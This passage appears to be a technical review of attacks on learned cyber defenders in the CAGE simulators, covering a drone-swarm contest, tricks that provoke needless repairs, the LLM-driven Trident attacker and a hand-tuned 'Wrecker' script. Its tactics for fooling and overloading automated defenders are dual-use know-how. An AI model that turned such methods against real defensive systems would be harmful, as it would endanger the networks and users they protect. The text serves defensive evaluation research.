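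A limit on how much each agent can take would help more. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) simulates a water store with such a limit, though it studies cooperation and has no adversary. Four learned controllers each open or close a valve. The store starts with 0.5 units, and each open valve takes 0.025 per step. If the store regained 0.05 per step, four open valves would empty it in 10 steps. A compromised controller that never closed its valve would take half the inflow, and the other three could keep the store from running out by sharing the rest.

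*From Thinker to Society* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for AI agents that share computing resources, which is to isolate each agent's resources from the start. It describes a hijacked agent that sends queries designed to use as much computation as possible, which slows the shared processors. If the agent that assigns tasks stalls, the agents waiting for it stop too. Isolation limits how much a single agent can consume, but an adversary can still do more damage by taking over several agents.

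### A drone swarm with limited bandwidth

CAGE 3 includes an adversary that attacks a shared resource. The contest accepted entries from 30 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to DST Group's *Call for Submissions*. In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) describe the contest's rules and the defenders they built for it.

Eighteen drones form a radio network that carries messages for people on the ground. The drones move according to a randomised algorithm that neither side controls. Each has 100 units of bandwidth per step, and an ordinary message uses one unit on every drone along its route. One message starts from each drone at every step.

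All the drones have malware hidden in their firmware. At each step, there is a 5% chance that it activates on a random drone, and a red agent then replaces the blue agent there. The red agent follows one of six scripted strategies and occasionally switches to another at random. The strategies do four kinds of harm:

- **Seizing:** Red breaks into a neighbouring drone. Each attempt fails half the time, and the blue agent on that drone has one step to remove the intruder before it takes full control.
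- **Flooding:** Red uses up all the bandwidth of another drone, which can be anywhere in the swarm if a route exists. This never fails when the target is reachable, but every drone along the route flags it as malicious.
- **Blocking:** The seized drone drops all traffic to one of its neighbours.
- **Intercepting:** Red secretly reads messages.

A blue agent can remove a partial intruder from its own drone, which works 90% of the time, or retake a seized drone from a distance, which works 75% of the time. It can also block or unblock traffic to a particular drone, or do nothing. Blocking a seized drone can stop it from flooding others but also stops legitimate messages that need to pass through it.

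Retaking a drone uses 10 units of bandwidth on every drone along the route, so repairs compete with the messages they are meant to protect. At most 18 ordinary messages can cross a drone in one step, which leaves 82 units for repairs. Eight repairs fit, but a ninth could make the drone drop traffic. The network also falsely flags 15% of repairs as malicious, so a defender that reacts to every alarm may respond to a teammate's repair with another repair.

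### How the learned defenders did

The team loses one point for each message that fails because someone blocks or intercepts it, a drone lacks the bandwidth to send it, or it has no route. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the worst score is −9,000. Dividing a score by −9,000 gives the approximate share of messages that failed. Hicks and colleagues averaged scores over 1,000 episodes. Their learned defenders used PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based.

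| Defenders | Average score | Messages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (no malware) | −355.3 | 4% |
| All do nothing | −8,292.1 | 92% |
| All retake random drones | −8,309.7 | 92% |
| All remove intruders from their own drone | −7,396.8 | 82% |
| Learned, without messages between defenders | −7,617.8 | 85% |
| Learned, with messages between defenders | −6,745.3 | 75% |
| Expert rules | −1,577.7 | 18% |
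| 7 with expert rules, 11 learned | −1,487.9 | 17% |

Defenders that made constant repairs did no better than defenders that did nothing. Congestion may partly explain this, but the repairing defenders also chose their targets at random and ignored intruders on their own drones.

Under the expert rules, every healthy drone sends its neighbours a short identifying message at each step. When a drone stops sending these messages, its neighbours assume that red has seized it, warn the rest of the swarm and try to block or retake it. The ordinary learned defenders could not easily discover this strategy because it requires remembering which neighbours have recently sent messages, and their observations did not include that information.

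Hicks and colleagues then gave the learned defenders a summary of this information. During training, they also removed the penalty for messages with no route, because the defenders cannot prevent those failures. A fully learned team scored −6,884.4 with both changes and −6,770.5 with only the summary, so removing the penalty did not improve the average score in this comparison.

The larger gain came from placing learned defenders in a team of experts, starting with one and gradually adding more. The best mixture slightly outperformed the experts alone, but performance declined beyond 14 learned defenders. Hicks and colleagues did not use centralised training and suspect that a fully learned team would need it to do much better.

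These scores combine all four kinds of harm, so they do not show how much damage flooding did. They also do not show how the defenders would cope with an attacker that chose its targets well, because Red's scripts select a drone to flood at random or by distance. If the swarm had split into two groups of nine, connected through a single drone, an attacker could stop about half of all messages by flooding that drone. The simulator would allow such a test, and DST Group's guide to the code, *Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG)*, explains how to replace the red agent.

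### Services and repairs in CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, the shared resources are the machines and services that green users need for their work. Besides Impact, a red agent with full control of a host can use the Degrade action, which makes the user's work there fail much more often.

Blue agents can also deprive users of these resources by blocking connections or, as *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* points out, by restoring a host. Restore takes five steps, according to TTCP, and the user cannot work on the host during that time. The penalty for each failed attempt to work is one point in most zones, but 10 in an operational zone during its own mission. One Restore there during the mission could therefore lead to a penalty of up to 50 points if the user tried to work at every step, about a quarter of the average loss that Rice and colleagues measured for KEEP over a whole episode.

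This penalty comes on top of the one for using Restore. CAGE 2 also penalises Restore, and *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes that Restore is the only blue action there with its own negative reward.

Restoring a degraded host may therefore not be worthwhile. If half of a user's attempts to work on it fail, the user loses as much work in 10 steps as during one Restore. An intruder elsewhere in the same zone needs at least eight steps to exploit the host again, gain full control and degrade it. If blue restored the host immediately each time, the user could lose five steps of work in every 13, compared with 6.5 if blue left it alone. The penalty for Restore could cancel this small benefit. However, an intruder left in place could use the host for Impact.

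### Provoking unnecessary repairs

An attacker might exploit these costs by making healthy hosts look compromised. The rules of CAGE 4 already allow it to raise alerts, so it would not have to falsify any observations. Its fast scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of triggering an alert, while a slower scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. About 1% of users' actions also trigger false alerts, so an alert does not prove that there is an intruder.

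With the fast scan, red needs an average of 1.3 steps to raise an alert. If blue responds with Restore, the repair takes five steps. Blue cannot cancel it or do anything else during that time, and no other defender can cover for it. A red agent that already had user access to an operational server could use those five steps to gain full control and complete Impact, which together take four steps.

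Red could also compromise a host and then use its Withdraw action, which removes Red from the host in one step. Blue might later restore the host even though it was already clean.

Whether these tricks would work depends on how the defender responds to alerts. Its Analyse action takes two steps to look for files linked to recent alerts and leaves the host in use. A defender that analyses first would waste less time on false alarms, though a steady stream of alerts could still keep it busy. A defender that has learned to restore a host after one alert would be more vulnerable. A defender trained against the stock attacker learns how often alerts are genuine with that attacker, and a noisier attacker could make them much less reliable.

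The threat catalogue *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) includes a related attack on agents that share a planning system. False signals from several places force the system to keep revising its plans until it has no capacity left for the team.

Researchers could test for provoked repairs in CAGE 4 by freezing a trained defence team and letting red scan but not exploit anything. They would need to turn off phishing and other accidental infections, so that every Restore would be unnecessary. Comparing the number of Restore actions with and without the scans would show how many the attacker had provoked. A second run with exploits allowed could measure whether red completes Impact more often while the defenders are busy.

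The expert rules in CAGE 3 may have a similar weakness. A drone that receives a warning about a teammate tries to block or retake that teammate, so a seized drone could send false warnings about healthy ones. The swarm would then use bandwidth on unnecessary repairs. In the experiments, seized drones stopped sending messages, but Hicks and colleagues expect that real attackers would try to use the protocol against the swarm.

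## Adaptive attackers against learned network defenders

The last three CAGE challenges came with scripted attackers: two in CAGE 2, six strategies in CAGE 3 and the default attacker in CAGE 4. A script runs quickly enough for the long training a defender needs, and it gives every contestant the same opponent. But a good score may show only that the defender has learned one script's behaviour.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, which presents an attack on trained network defenders, express the defender's situation as

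T(s′ | s, a, c).

The next state of the network, s′, depends on the present state s, the defenders' actions a and the attacker's program c. If c never changes, the attacker is part of the defenders' environment, just as the frozen victim was part of the environment for Gleave and colleagues' adversary.

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019), Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka studied defenders that keep reconfiguring a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They warned that a policy trained against one opponent overfits to it, so they looked for an equilibrium between attacker and defender using the double oracle method, which keeps adding new policies to both sides' collections. Xue and colleagues later applied much the same approach to message filters.

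Many other studies kept a fixed attacker. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, reviewed 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 for 11 common mistakes. They found that 23 papers fully made the mistake of ignoring how the security problem changes over time, and another 13 partly did. Its most common form was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, behave in a fixed way. They argue that a defender can look robust in such a test and then fail without warning when an attacker changes tactics.

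Masukawa and colleagues cite the review as showing that using a fixed attacker is one of the field's most common evaluation mistakes. But the review's category for this mistake also covers software updates and changes to the network, and it ranks sixth of the 11 categories when partial cases count. The review left out multi-agent systems, so its figures do not cover the CAGE 4 teams.

### Defenders that meet an unfamiliar script

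A defender can fail against an attacker that follows a different script from the one used in training, even if that attacker wasn't trained to beat it. McFadden and colleagues showed this in MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE 2, using that contest's two attackers. B-line goes straight for the critical server, while Meander tries to compromise the whole network on its way there. The table gives the defenders' average scores, where zero is the best possible.

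| Attacker in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained only against B-line lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. McFadden and colleagues recommend training against varied attackers, and the defender trained against both avoided the worst result. But it lost twice as many points to B-line as the B-line specialist did. Across both attackers, it was only 1.2 points better than that specialist, well within the margin of error. Its worst result was no better than the Meander specialist's.

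Changing the order of moves did similar damage. In the standard version, the defender acts before the attacker in each step. A defender trained this way scored −17.2, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of a defender trained with the attacker moving first fell much less when the order changed, from −15.8 to −21.0. Real intruders do not take turns, so a defender needs to cope with both orders.

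### A defender that guesses wrong

One way to handle two attackers is to train a specialist for each and work out which one is attacking. Cardiff, a leading entry in CAGE 2, trained one expert policy for B-line and one for Meander, and used a hand-written rule to choose between them.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested Cardiff against slower versions of the two attackers. At each turn, the slower attacker had a 50% chance of doing nothing and otherwise made its usual move. It had no new abilities and had not learned anything about Cardiff.

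Against the slower Meander, Cardiff chose the expert for B-line, and its score became 1,982% worse in the worst case. The percentage is large partly because Cardiff normally lost few points. Its usual score against Meander over 100 steps was −16.60, so if the 1,982% refers to games of that length, the score fell to about −346. This is still a severe failure against an attacker that should have been easier to stop.

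Cardiff also had an expert for Meander, so the mistake was in identifying the attacker. An intruder who knew the rule might cause the same mistake by pausing deliberately. This would take much less work than training an adversarial policy, though King and colleagues did not test an attacker that chose when to pause.

They compared Cardiff with a defender of their own, which works on a graph of the network and uses one policy for both attackers. Their defender lost about half as many points to the slower B-line as to the normal one, and did about as well against the slower Meander as against the normal one, or slightly better. The comparison is informative even though they designed both the defender and the test, because their defender had not trained against the slower attackers either. Cardiff remained slightly better under the original contest rules, with a total of −54.57 compared with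 −57.30.

The same graph defender was robust to a slower attacker, but it failed when King and colleagues changed the order in which the simulator listed the hosts. Its total score fell to −1,950.72, close to the −1,999.41 from choosing actions at random. This version of the defender joined the information about all the hosts into one fixed list, so it depended on their order. Two other versions processed each host in the same way regardless of its position, and their scores changed by less than 2%.

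King and colleagues also entered KEEP, a team of five graph-based defenders, in CAGE 4. KEEP finished fifth and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. It became one of the targets of Trident.

### How Trident builds an attacker

Trident uses large language models, which are neural networks trained on text that can also write programs. Masukawa and colleagues wanted an attacker that could study a defender's behaviour and develop a strategy against it. The attacker works as follows:

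1. A model called the Summarizer condenses the record of an earlier episode. It keeps every important success, such as gaining full control of a host, and a random sample of the scans and failed attempts.
2. A second model, the Planner, reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. A third model, the Coder, turns the strategy into a red policy that the simulator can run. If the policy contains errors, the Coder has up to three attempts to repair it.
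4. The policy plays a whole episode against the frozen defenders.
5. The result gives the Planner a reward, and training changes the Planner's weights to make successful strategies more likely.

Only the Planner learns. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate copy of this relatively small model, which has seven billion parameters, against each defender. The earlier episodes come from a collection they made with 12 scripted attackers in CAGE 4, so the Planner starts with examples of how the defenders respond to different tactics.

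The Coder can change only the stock attacker's action probabilities, its preferences among hosts and the way it processes observations. Every red agent in the network uses the resulting policy. In one example, the Planner changed the strategy from exploration to exploitation. The new policy gave hosts under full control three times the priority of hosts it had only discovered or scanned, and hosts with user access twice the priority. The stock attacker treats all of these equally.

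This is a black-box attack, because the Planner never receives the defenders' weights or observations. The rules also forbid the red policy from reading hidden information in the simulator, such as which services are decoys. But the attacker needs to run many episodes against the defenders, which would be difficult on a live network. An attacker could run them privately with a simulator and a copy of the defenders, both of which are publicly available for KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

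### Why this is a one-step problem

An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker in CAGE 4 makes a decision at each of 500 steps and has to work out which decisions led to its success. The Planner chooses one strategy per episode and then receives one reward. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some information (the context), makes a choice, and gets a reward that does not depend on any later choices of its own.

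If C is the summary and c is the red policy that results from the Planner's strategy, training tries to maximise

J = E[R(c)], with c drawn from π(· | C).

π is the Planner's policy, including the Coder's translation, and R(c) is the reward for an episode. E also averages over chance events during the episode, because the same red policy may succeed in one run and fail in another.

Masukawa and colleagues chose this approach because querying a language model for every action would take too much computation. The approach also avoids the problem of dividing credit among hundreds of actions. However, the Planner cannot react once the episode has begun, and the red policy can respond to what it observes only by rules that the Planner and Coder set in advance. Trident therefore adapts to a defender between episodes during training, then attacks with a fixed program.

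For each summary, the Planner proposes eight strategies. The training method, called GRPO, compares their rewards with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If the average reward is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, a strategy with a reward of 7 gets A = 1.5 and becomes more likely, while one with a reward of 3 gets A = −0.5 and becomes less likely. The method compares each strategy with the other seven, so it does not need a critic to estimate the expected reward.

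### What the attacker is rewarded for

The reward comes from the attacker's own record of the episode. For a policy that runs properly, it is

R = Σₑ qₑnₑ + (2/T)·Σₑ nₑ − Σ_f s_f m_f.

Here nₑ is the number of successes of type e and qₑ is the value of each. The number of mistakes of type f is m_f, and s_f is the penalty for each. T is the number of steps. In CAGE 4, the values are:

| Event | Effect on reward |
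|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a host | +0.3 |
| Completing Impact | +0.2 |
| Gaining user access | +0.1 |
| Scanning successfully | +0.05 |
| Failing to exploit a host | −0.1 |
| Choosing an invalid action | −0.05 |

An attacker that scans one host, gains user access and then full control, and completes Impact 10 times earns 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.45. Four failed exploits subtract 0.4, which leaves 2.05. The middle term of the formula adds about 0.05, for a total of about 2.10. The training system limits the final reward to between −1 and 100.

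A policy that still cannot run after the repairs receives −5, and an empty policy receives −10. Each attempt to read hidden information also incurs a penalty of 10. These penalties are large compared with the values in the table, so they create a strong incentive for the Planner to propose strategies that the Coder can implement within the rules.

Masukawa and colleagues included the middle term to reward rapid attacks, but it can hardly do so in CAGE 4. Every episode has 500 steps, so the term adds 0.004 for each success, whether early or late. When they removed the term, H-MARL Expert's average return under attack changed only from −850 to −836, although results varied more between training runs.

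The attacker's reward is a substitute for the defenders' score, which a real attacker would not know. The two do not match exactly. Full control earns the attacker more than Impact, but CAGE 4 does not penalise the defenders for losing control of a host as such. Degrading services earns the attacker no listed reward, although it lowers the defenders' score by disrupting users' work. Even so, the correlation between the attacker's reward and the defenders' score ranged from −0.87 to −0.94 across the CAGE 4 defenders, so strategies that earned more also tended to do more damage.

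### What the defenders lost

Masukawa and colleagues tested Trident against four defence teams in CAGE 4 and one defender in CyberWheel, another network simulator. They averaged the CAGE 4 results over 500 episodes in each of three runs. For comparison, the table also includes an attacker that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning and the Planner's language model before any training.

| Defender | Stock attacker | Ordinary learned attacker | Untrained Planner | Trident | Points lost to Trident | Loss as a percentage |
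|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| Decentralised PPO | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| "HMARL4" | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

The KEEP result comes from a new copy trained with the public code, so it does not test the released weights. In the decentralised PPO team, each defender learned separately from its own observations. CyberWheel has a different stock attacker and scoring system, so its returns are not comparable with the others.

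It is unclear which defence team HMARL4 is. Masukawa and colleagues call H-MARL Expert "HMARL3", so HMARL4 might be H-MARL Meta, in which a learned master policy replaces the expert rules, but neither the main text nor the appendix confirms this. Rice and colleagues note that H-MARL Meta's published score is −181.62. HMARL4 scored −941 against the stock attacker, so it is either a different team or H-MARL Meta performing far below its published level. Either way, it was a poor defender before Trident attacked it.

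### Where the 628% comes from

The paper's headline result is that Trident worsened the CAGE 4 defenders' scores by an average of 628%. This figure is the mean of the four percentages in the table, each of which divides the points a team lost to Trident by the points it normally loses to the stock attacker.

The best defenders normally lose few points, so the same additional loss is a larger percentage of their normal score. If an attack makes two teams lose an additional 1,000 points each, the loss is 1,000% for a team that normally scores −100 and 100% for one that normally scores −1,000. Similarly, HMARL4 lost almost twice as many additional points as H-MARL Expert, but its percentage loss was only about a quarter as large.

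Adding up the points before calculating the percentage reduces this effect. Together, the four teams lost 1,447 points to the stock attacker and 6,892 to Trident, still an increase of 376%. The defenders' individual percentages should not be used to rank them, because H-MARL Expert had the best score under attack and HMARL4 the worst.

The return of −850 may also understate how badly H-MARL Expert can do. In a further experiment, Masukawa and colleagues gave the Coder only one attempt to write each policy. Two of the three training runs produced weaker attackers than usual, with returns of −646 and −741, but the third lowered the return to −1,358. They treat the third run as an outlier and prefer the usual version, which allows repairs and whose three runs all came within seven points of −850. That makes sense for a method that should work reliably, but one successful attacker is enough to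 do damage, and this run shows that the usual version had not found the worst case.

### How much the training added

Even without training, the Planner lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 465 points, about two-thirds of the reduction it achieved after training. Training mattered most against KEEP and the decentralised PPO team, where the untrained Planner did only about a sixth of the damage that the trained one did.

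These comparisons slightly favour the untrained model because its average excludes policies that failed to run, while Trident's includes them. Even so, the results suggest that the stock attacker was easy to improve on, since a language model that had not been trained to attack these defenders could do much more damage by adjusting the script.

Other untrained language models were less effective. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, worsened the CAGE 4 scores by 49% on average, compared with 183% for the small one. Asking the small model to reason step by step reduced its effect to 52%. But the researchers developed their instructions by testing them on the small model, which they acknowledge gave it an advantage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that small models are better at this task, and it includes none of the stronger models available in 2026.

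Masukawa and colleagues claim that scripted attackers entirely fail to find the weaknesses that Trident exploits, but they report the defenders' returns against only one script, the stock attacker. The table would also be more useful with returns against other scripts. The 12 that supplied Trident's examples include one focused on Impact in the operational zones and another focused on degrading services. At least one of these teams did about as badly against a simple script as against Trident: H-MARL Expert scored −843 against Wrecker, the attacker that Rice and colleagues set by hand.

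### Why the ordinary learned attacker did worse in CAGE 4

The ordinary learned attacker used PPO to choose an action and a target at every step. In CAGE 4, it did far less damage than Trident and less than the untrained Planner. Against HMARL4, it did less damage than the stock attacker, with the defenders losing 315 points instead of their usual 941.

Masukawa and colleagues conclude that limited experience is unlikely to explain the PPO attacker's weaker results, since it trained for 4 million steps (8,000 episodes), while Trident used 1.2 million (2,400 episodes).

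However, Trident adjusted a script that could already scan a host, exploit it and gain full control. The PPO attacker kept the script's record of each host but had to learn which action to take and where. Many of the combinations it could choose were invalid at any given time, and an invalid choice wasted the step. It may therefore have needed much more training than it got. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million steps, five times as many as the PPO attacker had, even though their game had only two players.

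The result against HMARL4 also suggests that PPO had not learned the task well. PPO could in principle have imitated the stock attacker, so a well-trained PPO attacker should have done at least as much damage. The experiment shows that Trident was more effective with this amount of training, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot find equally damaging policies.

### Decoys in CyberWheel

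The result was different in CyberWheel, where the PPO attacker lowered the defender's return from 4,575 to −66 and Trident lowered it to 36. Both methods removed almost all of the defender's reward. The difference between them, about 100 points, is small compared with the original return, and the results varied considerably between runs.

The network in this experiment has 15 hosts, five each in an outward-facing zone, a user zone and a server zone. The defender can place decoys (false targets) and earns points when the attacker wastes effort on them. The stock attacker follows a fixed search order and is easy to deceive. Much of the defender's usual return probably came from this, so a return near zero may mainly mean that the attacker stopped attacking decoys. The return alone does not show how many real servers the attacker disrupted. Testing the defender against an attacker that does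 nothing would help separate the loss of decoy points from the disruption of real servers, because that attacker would not fall for decoys either.

Trident learned to give up on a host after repeated failures, which can indicate a decoy. Masukawa and colleagues present this as a behaviour that the attacker discovered on its own. However, the reward function deducted 0.5 points for each contact with a decoy and added only 0.2 for disrupting a host. The Planner therefore had a strong incentive to avoid decoys, though it still had to learn how to recognise them.

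Without the penalty, the attacker's and defender's rewards rose together during training, because the attacker earned points by repeatedly attacking decoys and the defender earned points for deceiving it. An attacker trained that way would have made the defender look excellent, so the reliability of a test with a learned attacker depends on how the attacker is rewarded.

### Training defenders against adaptive attackers

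Masukawa and colleagues suggest using Trident to train stronger defenders, with each side improving in response to the other. McFadden and colleagues recommend the same general approach, then testing the defender against strategies it has not faced. Nobody has yet reported training a CAGE 4 team against Trident, so it is unknown how much of the lost score such training would recover.

After Gleave and colleagues retrained their humanoid runner, new adversaries still beat it, which suggests that one round of retraining would not be enough for network defenders either. Repeating the process could take a lot of computation. Training the new copy of KEEP took 500,000 episodes, while Trident needed 2,400 to find a strategy against it. The attacker's episodes also require language models running on powerful processors, so the gap in total computation is smaller than the gap in episodes. But if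 every new attacker required another full training run for the defenders, the attacker could adapt much faster than the defenders.

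## How much of the damage comes from flaws in the learned policy

An attacker that lowers a defence team's score may have found a weakness in the team's policy, or it may just be a stronger attacker that would hurt any defender. The score falls in both cases, so the fall alone cannot show which explanation is right. Masukawa and colleagues nonetheless take Trident's results as evidence that learned defenders are brittle.

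The Go adversaries in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) are weak players that win by tricking their victims into blunders, so general strength cannot explain their success. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a study of another network simulator, a learned attacker significantly lowered the return of every defender it faced, as one would expect from an attacker that is stronger in general.

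### How to separate the two causes

Let V(π, c) be the average return of defender π against attacker c, and let B(c) be the return of the best possible defender against the same attacker. The defender's shortfall is G(π, c) = B(c) − V(π, c). If c₀ is the stock attacker, the damage from replacing it with c is

V(π, c₀) − V(π, c) = [B(c₀) − B(c)] + [G(π, c) − G(π, c₀)].

The first bracket is the damage that even the best defender would suffer, so it measures the attacker's strength. The second is how much the attack widens the gap between this policy and the best defender. Suppose an attack lowers a team's return from −200 to −1,000 and the best defender's from −100 to −300. Of the team's 800 points of damage, 200 come from the attacker's strength and 600 from the wider gap.

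A policy that does worse than the best defender against a given attacker is not necessarily flawed. That best defender can prepare for one attacker alone, while a real defender does not know which attacker it will face. Exploitability avoids this problem by comparing the policy with equilibrium play, but nobody has calculated an equilibrium for CAGE 4.

Nobody knows B(c) for CAGE 4 either, but simpler tests can give a rough answer. Researchers can run the same attacker against a defender that follows simple rules and one that does nothing. A defender that does nothing has no learned habits to exploit, so any extra damage to it must come from the attacker's strength. They can also test an attacker trained against one team on a different team.

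### An attacker set by hand

Rice and colleagues built Wrecker by changing the stock attacker's settings by hand. They used Trident's strategy format, but no language model and no search for the best settings. Wrecker has the same actions as the stock attacker and chooses them with different probabilities:

| Situation | Next action | Stock attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known host, subnet unexplored | Scan it | 50% | 70% |
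| Scanned host, subnet unexplored | Exploit it | 50% | 80% |
| Scanned host, subnet explored | Exploit it | 75% | 80% |
| User access, subnet unexplored | Attempt full control | 50% | 90% |
| Full control, subnet unexplored | Impact | 25% | 55% |
| Full control, subnet unexplored | Degrade services | 25% | 40% |
| Full control, subnet explored | Impact | 50% | 55% |
| Full control, subnet explored | Degrade services | 50% | 45% |

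Wrecker also returns more often to hosts it already controls. The stock attacker chooses its next host at random, while Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on hosts it fully controls. If an attacker knew 10 hosts and fully controlled one, an even choice would select that host 10% of the time, while Wrecker would select it about 64% of the time.

| Defence team | Stock attacker | Wrecker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
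| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −2,084 (retrained copy) |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −850 |

Both teams lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as to the stock attacker. A few changes made by hand did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as an attacker trained to beat it.

Rice and colleagues ran the released weights of both teams for 100 episodes, while the Trident tests were longer and used the retrained KEEP. The H-MARL Expert results are more directly comparable, because the weights in Trident's repository are identical to the released ones.

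Two learned teams could suffer similar losses because they share a weakness. Testing a defender that does nothing against Wrecker, alongside both teams, would therefore be more informative than testing the two teams alone. Rice and colleagues ran such a defender only against the stock attacker, where it scored −6,593.

Unfamiliar tactics alone did not hurt KEEP. Rice and colleagues also tested it against eight of the scripts that Masukawa and colleagues had used to collect example episodes. Its returns ranged from −99 to −206, and seven of the eight scripts did less damage than the stock attacker, so something more specific about Wrecker must explain the large loss it caused.

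### What made Wrecker so damaging

To find the source of the loss, Rice and colleagues tested KEEP against a series of attackers between the stock attacker and Wrecker. One had Wrecker's action probabilities but still chose hosts at random. The others added a growing preference for hosts under full control.

| Action probabilities | Weight on hosts under full control | KEEP's return | Further loss |
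|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Random choice of host | −187 | – |
| Wrecker | Random choice of host | −317 | 129 |
| Wrecker | 4% | −325 | 8 |
| Wrecker | 16% | −539 | 214 |
| Wrecker | 32% | −773 | 234 |
| Wrecker | 48% | −928 | 155 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,116 | 187 |

The new action probabilities account for 129 of the 928 points (14%) that Wrecker added to KEEP's loss. The rest came from Wrecker's preference for returning to hosts it already controlled. This split may depend on the order of the changes, and nobody tested the preference with the stock action probabilities. The preference would probably do less harm on its own, because the stock attacker often uses a controlled host to look for more hosts.

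Impact and Degrade are the two attacker actions that directly lower the defenders' score. The damage done through a compromised host therefore depends on how long attackers hold it and how often they return to it. If a defender takes 20 steps to remove an attacker, one that returns to the host in 10% of those steps has about 2 chances to do damage, while one that returns in 64% has about 13. If the defender took 5 steps instead, the second attacker would have about 3.

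Much of Wrecker's advantage thus seems to come from making better use of each compromised host, which would hurt any defender that leaves intruders in place. But the loss may also reflect a habit of slow repair that KEEP learned in training. The stock attacker moves around so much that a slow repair does little harm, so the team has less reason to learn to repair quickly. The loss can therefore result from both a stronger attacker and a policy trained against a weaker one.

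### A defender that knows where the intruder is

Rice and colleagues also wrote a simple defender that reads the true state of the network, which KEEP and H-MARL Expert cannot do. It restores any compromised host in its zones, but no host more than once every 30 steps. It never uses decoys, blocks traffic or removes an intruder by other means.

This defender scored −275 against Wrecker, according to the audit's appendix. That is 841 points better than KEEP and 568 better than H-MARL Expert. It ordered 73.8 Restores per episode and KEEP carried out 74.0, so the difference between their scores must come from which hosts they restored and when.

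This score gives a limit on how much of the damage was unavoidable. The best defender with full information would score at least −275 against Wrecker, and no defender can score above zero against the stock attacker. The first bracket in the formula can therefore be at most 275 points:

| Team | Damage added by Wrecker | Unavoidable even with full information | Avoidable with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
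| KEEP | 928 | At most 275 (30%) | At least 653 (70%) |
| H-MARL Expert | 706 | At most 275 (39%) | At least 431 (61%) |

A better-informed defender could have avoided most of the damage. But this avoidable damage may arise partly because the learned teams use their observations badly and partly because those observations contain too little information.

Missing information probably matters a lot. In another test, Rice and colleagues added a supervisory rule that could overrule KEEP's agents and order up to 77 Restores per episode. The rule improved KEEP's return against Wrecker by 241 points when it read the true state, but by only 35 when it had to rely on alerts. With alerts, it missed more than half of the compromised hosts, and only about 28% of the hosts it flagged were compromised at the time. Both gains are rough estimates, because the simulator ignored many of the rule's orders in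 the true-state version and may have done so in the alert version.

The alert rule was also crude, and a better policy might get more from the same alerts. The experiments did not include a rule-based defender acting alone against Wrecker with only the normal observations, which would be a useful comparison. If that defender scored well, a lack of information could not be the main problem.

Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP policy against Wrecker in three runs. Its average return improved by 26, 72 and 109 points, a small part of the 928 it had lost to Wrecker. In a similar test against the attacker with a 32% preference for controlled hosts, one run improved the return by 70 points and the other two worsened it by 52 and 124. KEEP may already be close to the best its observations allow, but the training may equally have been too short or badly tuned.

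Adaptation worked much better in a different scenario. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gave learned attackers new actions for denial of service and stealth. Against the attacker with both, a KEEP defender scored −894.1 and an adapted version scored −39.7. The attacker's success rate fell from 63% of episodes to zero. Most of the original loss was clearly avoidable. The adapted defender did only slightly worse than the original against the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander.

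### The score changes from one draw to the next

KEEP and H-MARL Expert assign each action a probability and draw one at random, so they do not always take the most probable one. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws, so running the same test twice can give different scores.

For KEEP, these draws cause 88.9% of the variation between episodes against the stock attacker and 98.4% against Wrecker. If σ_d is the standard deviation due to the draws and σ_e the standard deviation due to differences between episodes, the standard error of an average over n episodes is

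√((σ_d² + σ_e²)/n).

With 100 episodes, this is 6.3 points against the stock attacker (σ_d = 59.4, σ_e = 21.0) and 32.4 against Wrecker (σ_d = 321.0, σ_e = 41.1). An attack that lowers the score by hundreds of points is far outside this range. Smaller differences, such as the 8 points between the second and third attackers in the series above, are less certain.

The close match between Wrecker and Trident is also partly luck. Rice and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert against Wrecker with six sets of random draws, and the −843 used in the comparison was the team's best score of the six. The average was −883 and the worst was −916. Wrecker therefore did about as much damage to this team as Trident, and perhaps slightly more.

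Whether a policy samples its actions or always takes the highest-rated one can affect its return more than chance variation in the sampling. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its highest-rated action, its return against the stock attacker fell from −187 to −552. A study that sampled actions in the baseline but took the highest-rated action in the attack test could therefore report a loss of 195% even if the attacker were the same in both.

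### Orders that the simulator ignores

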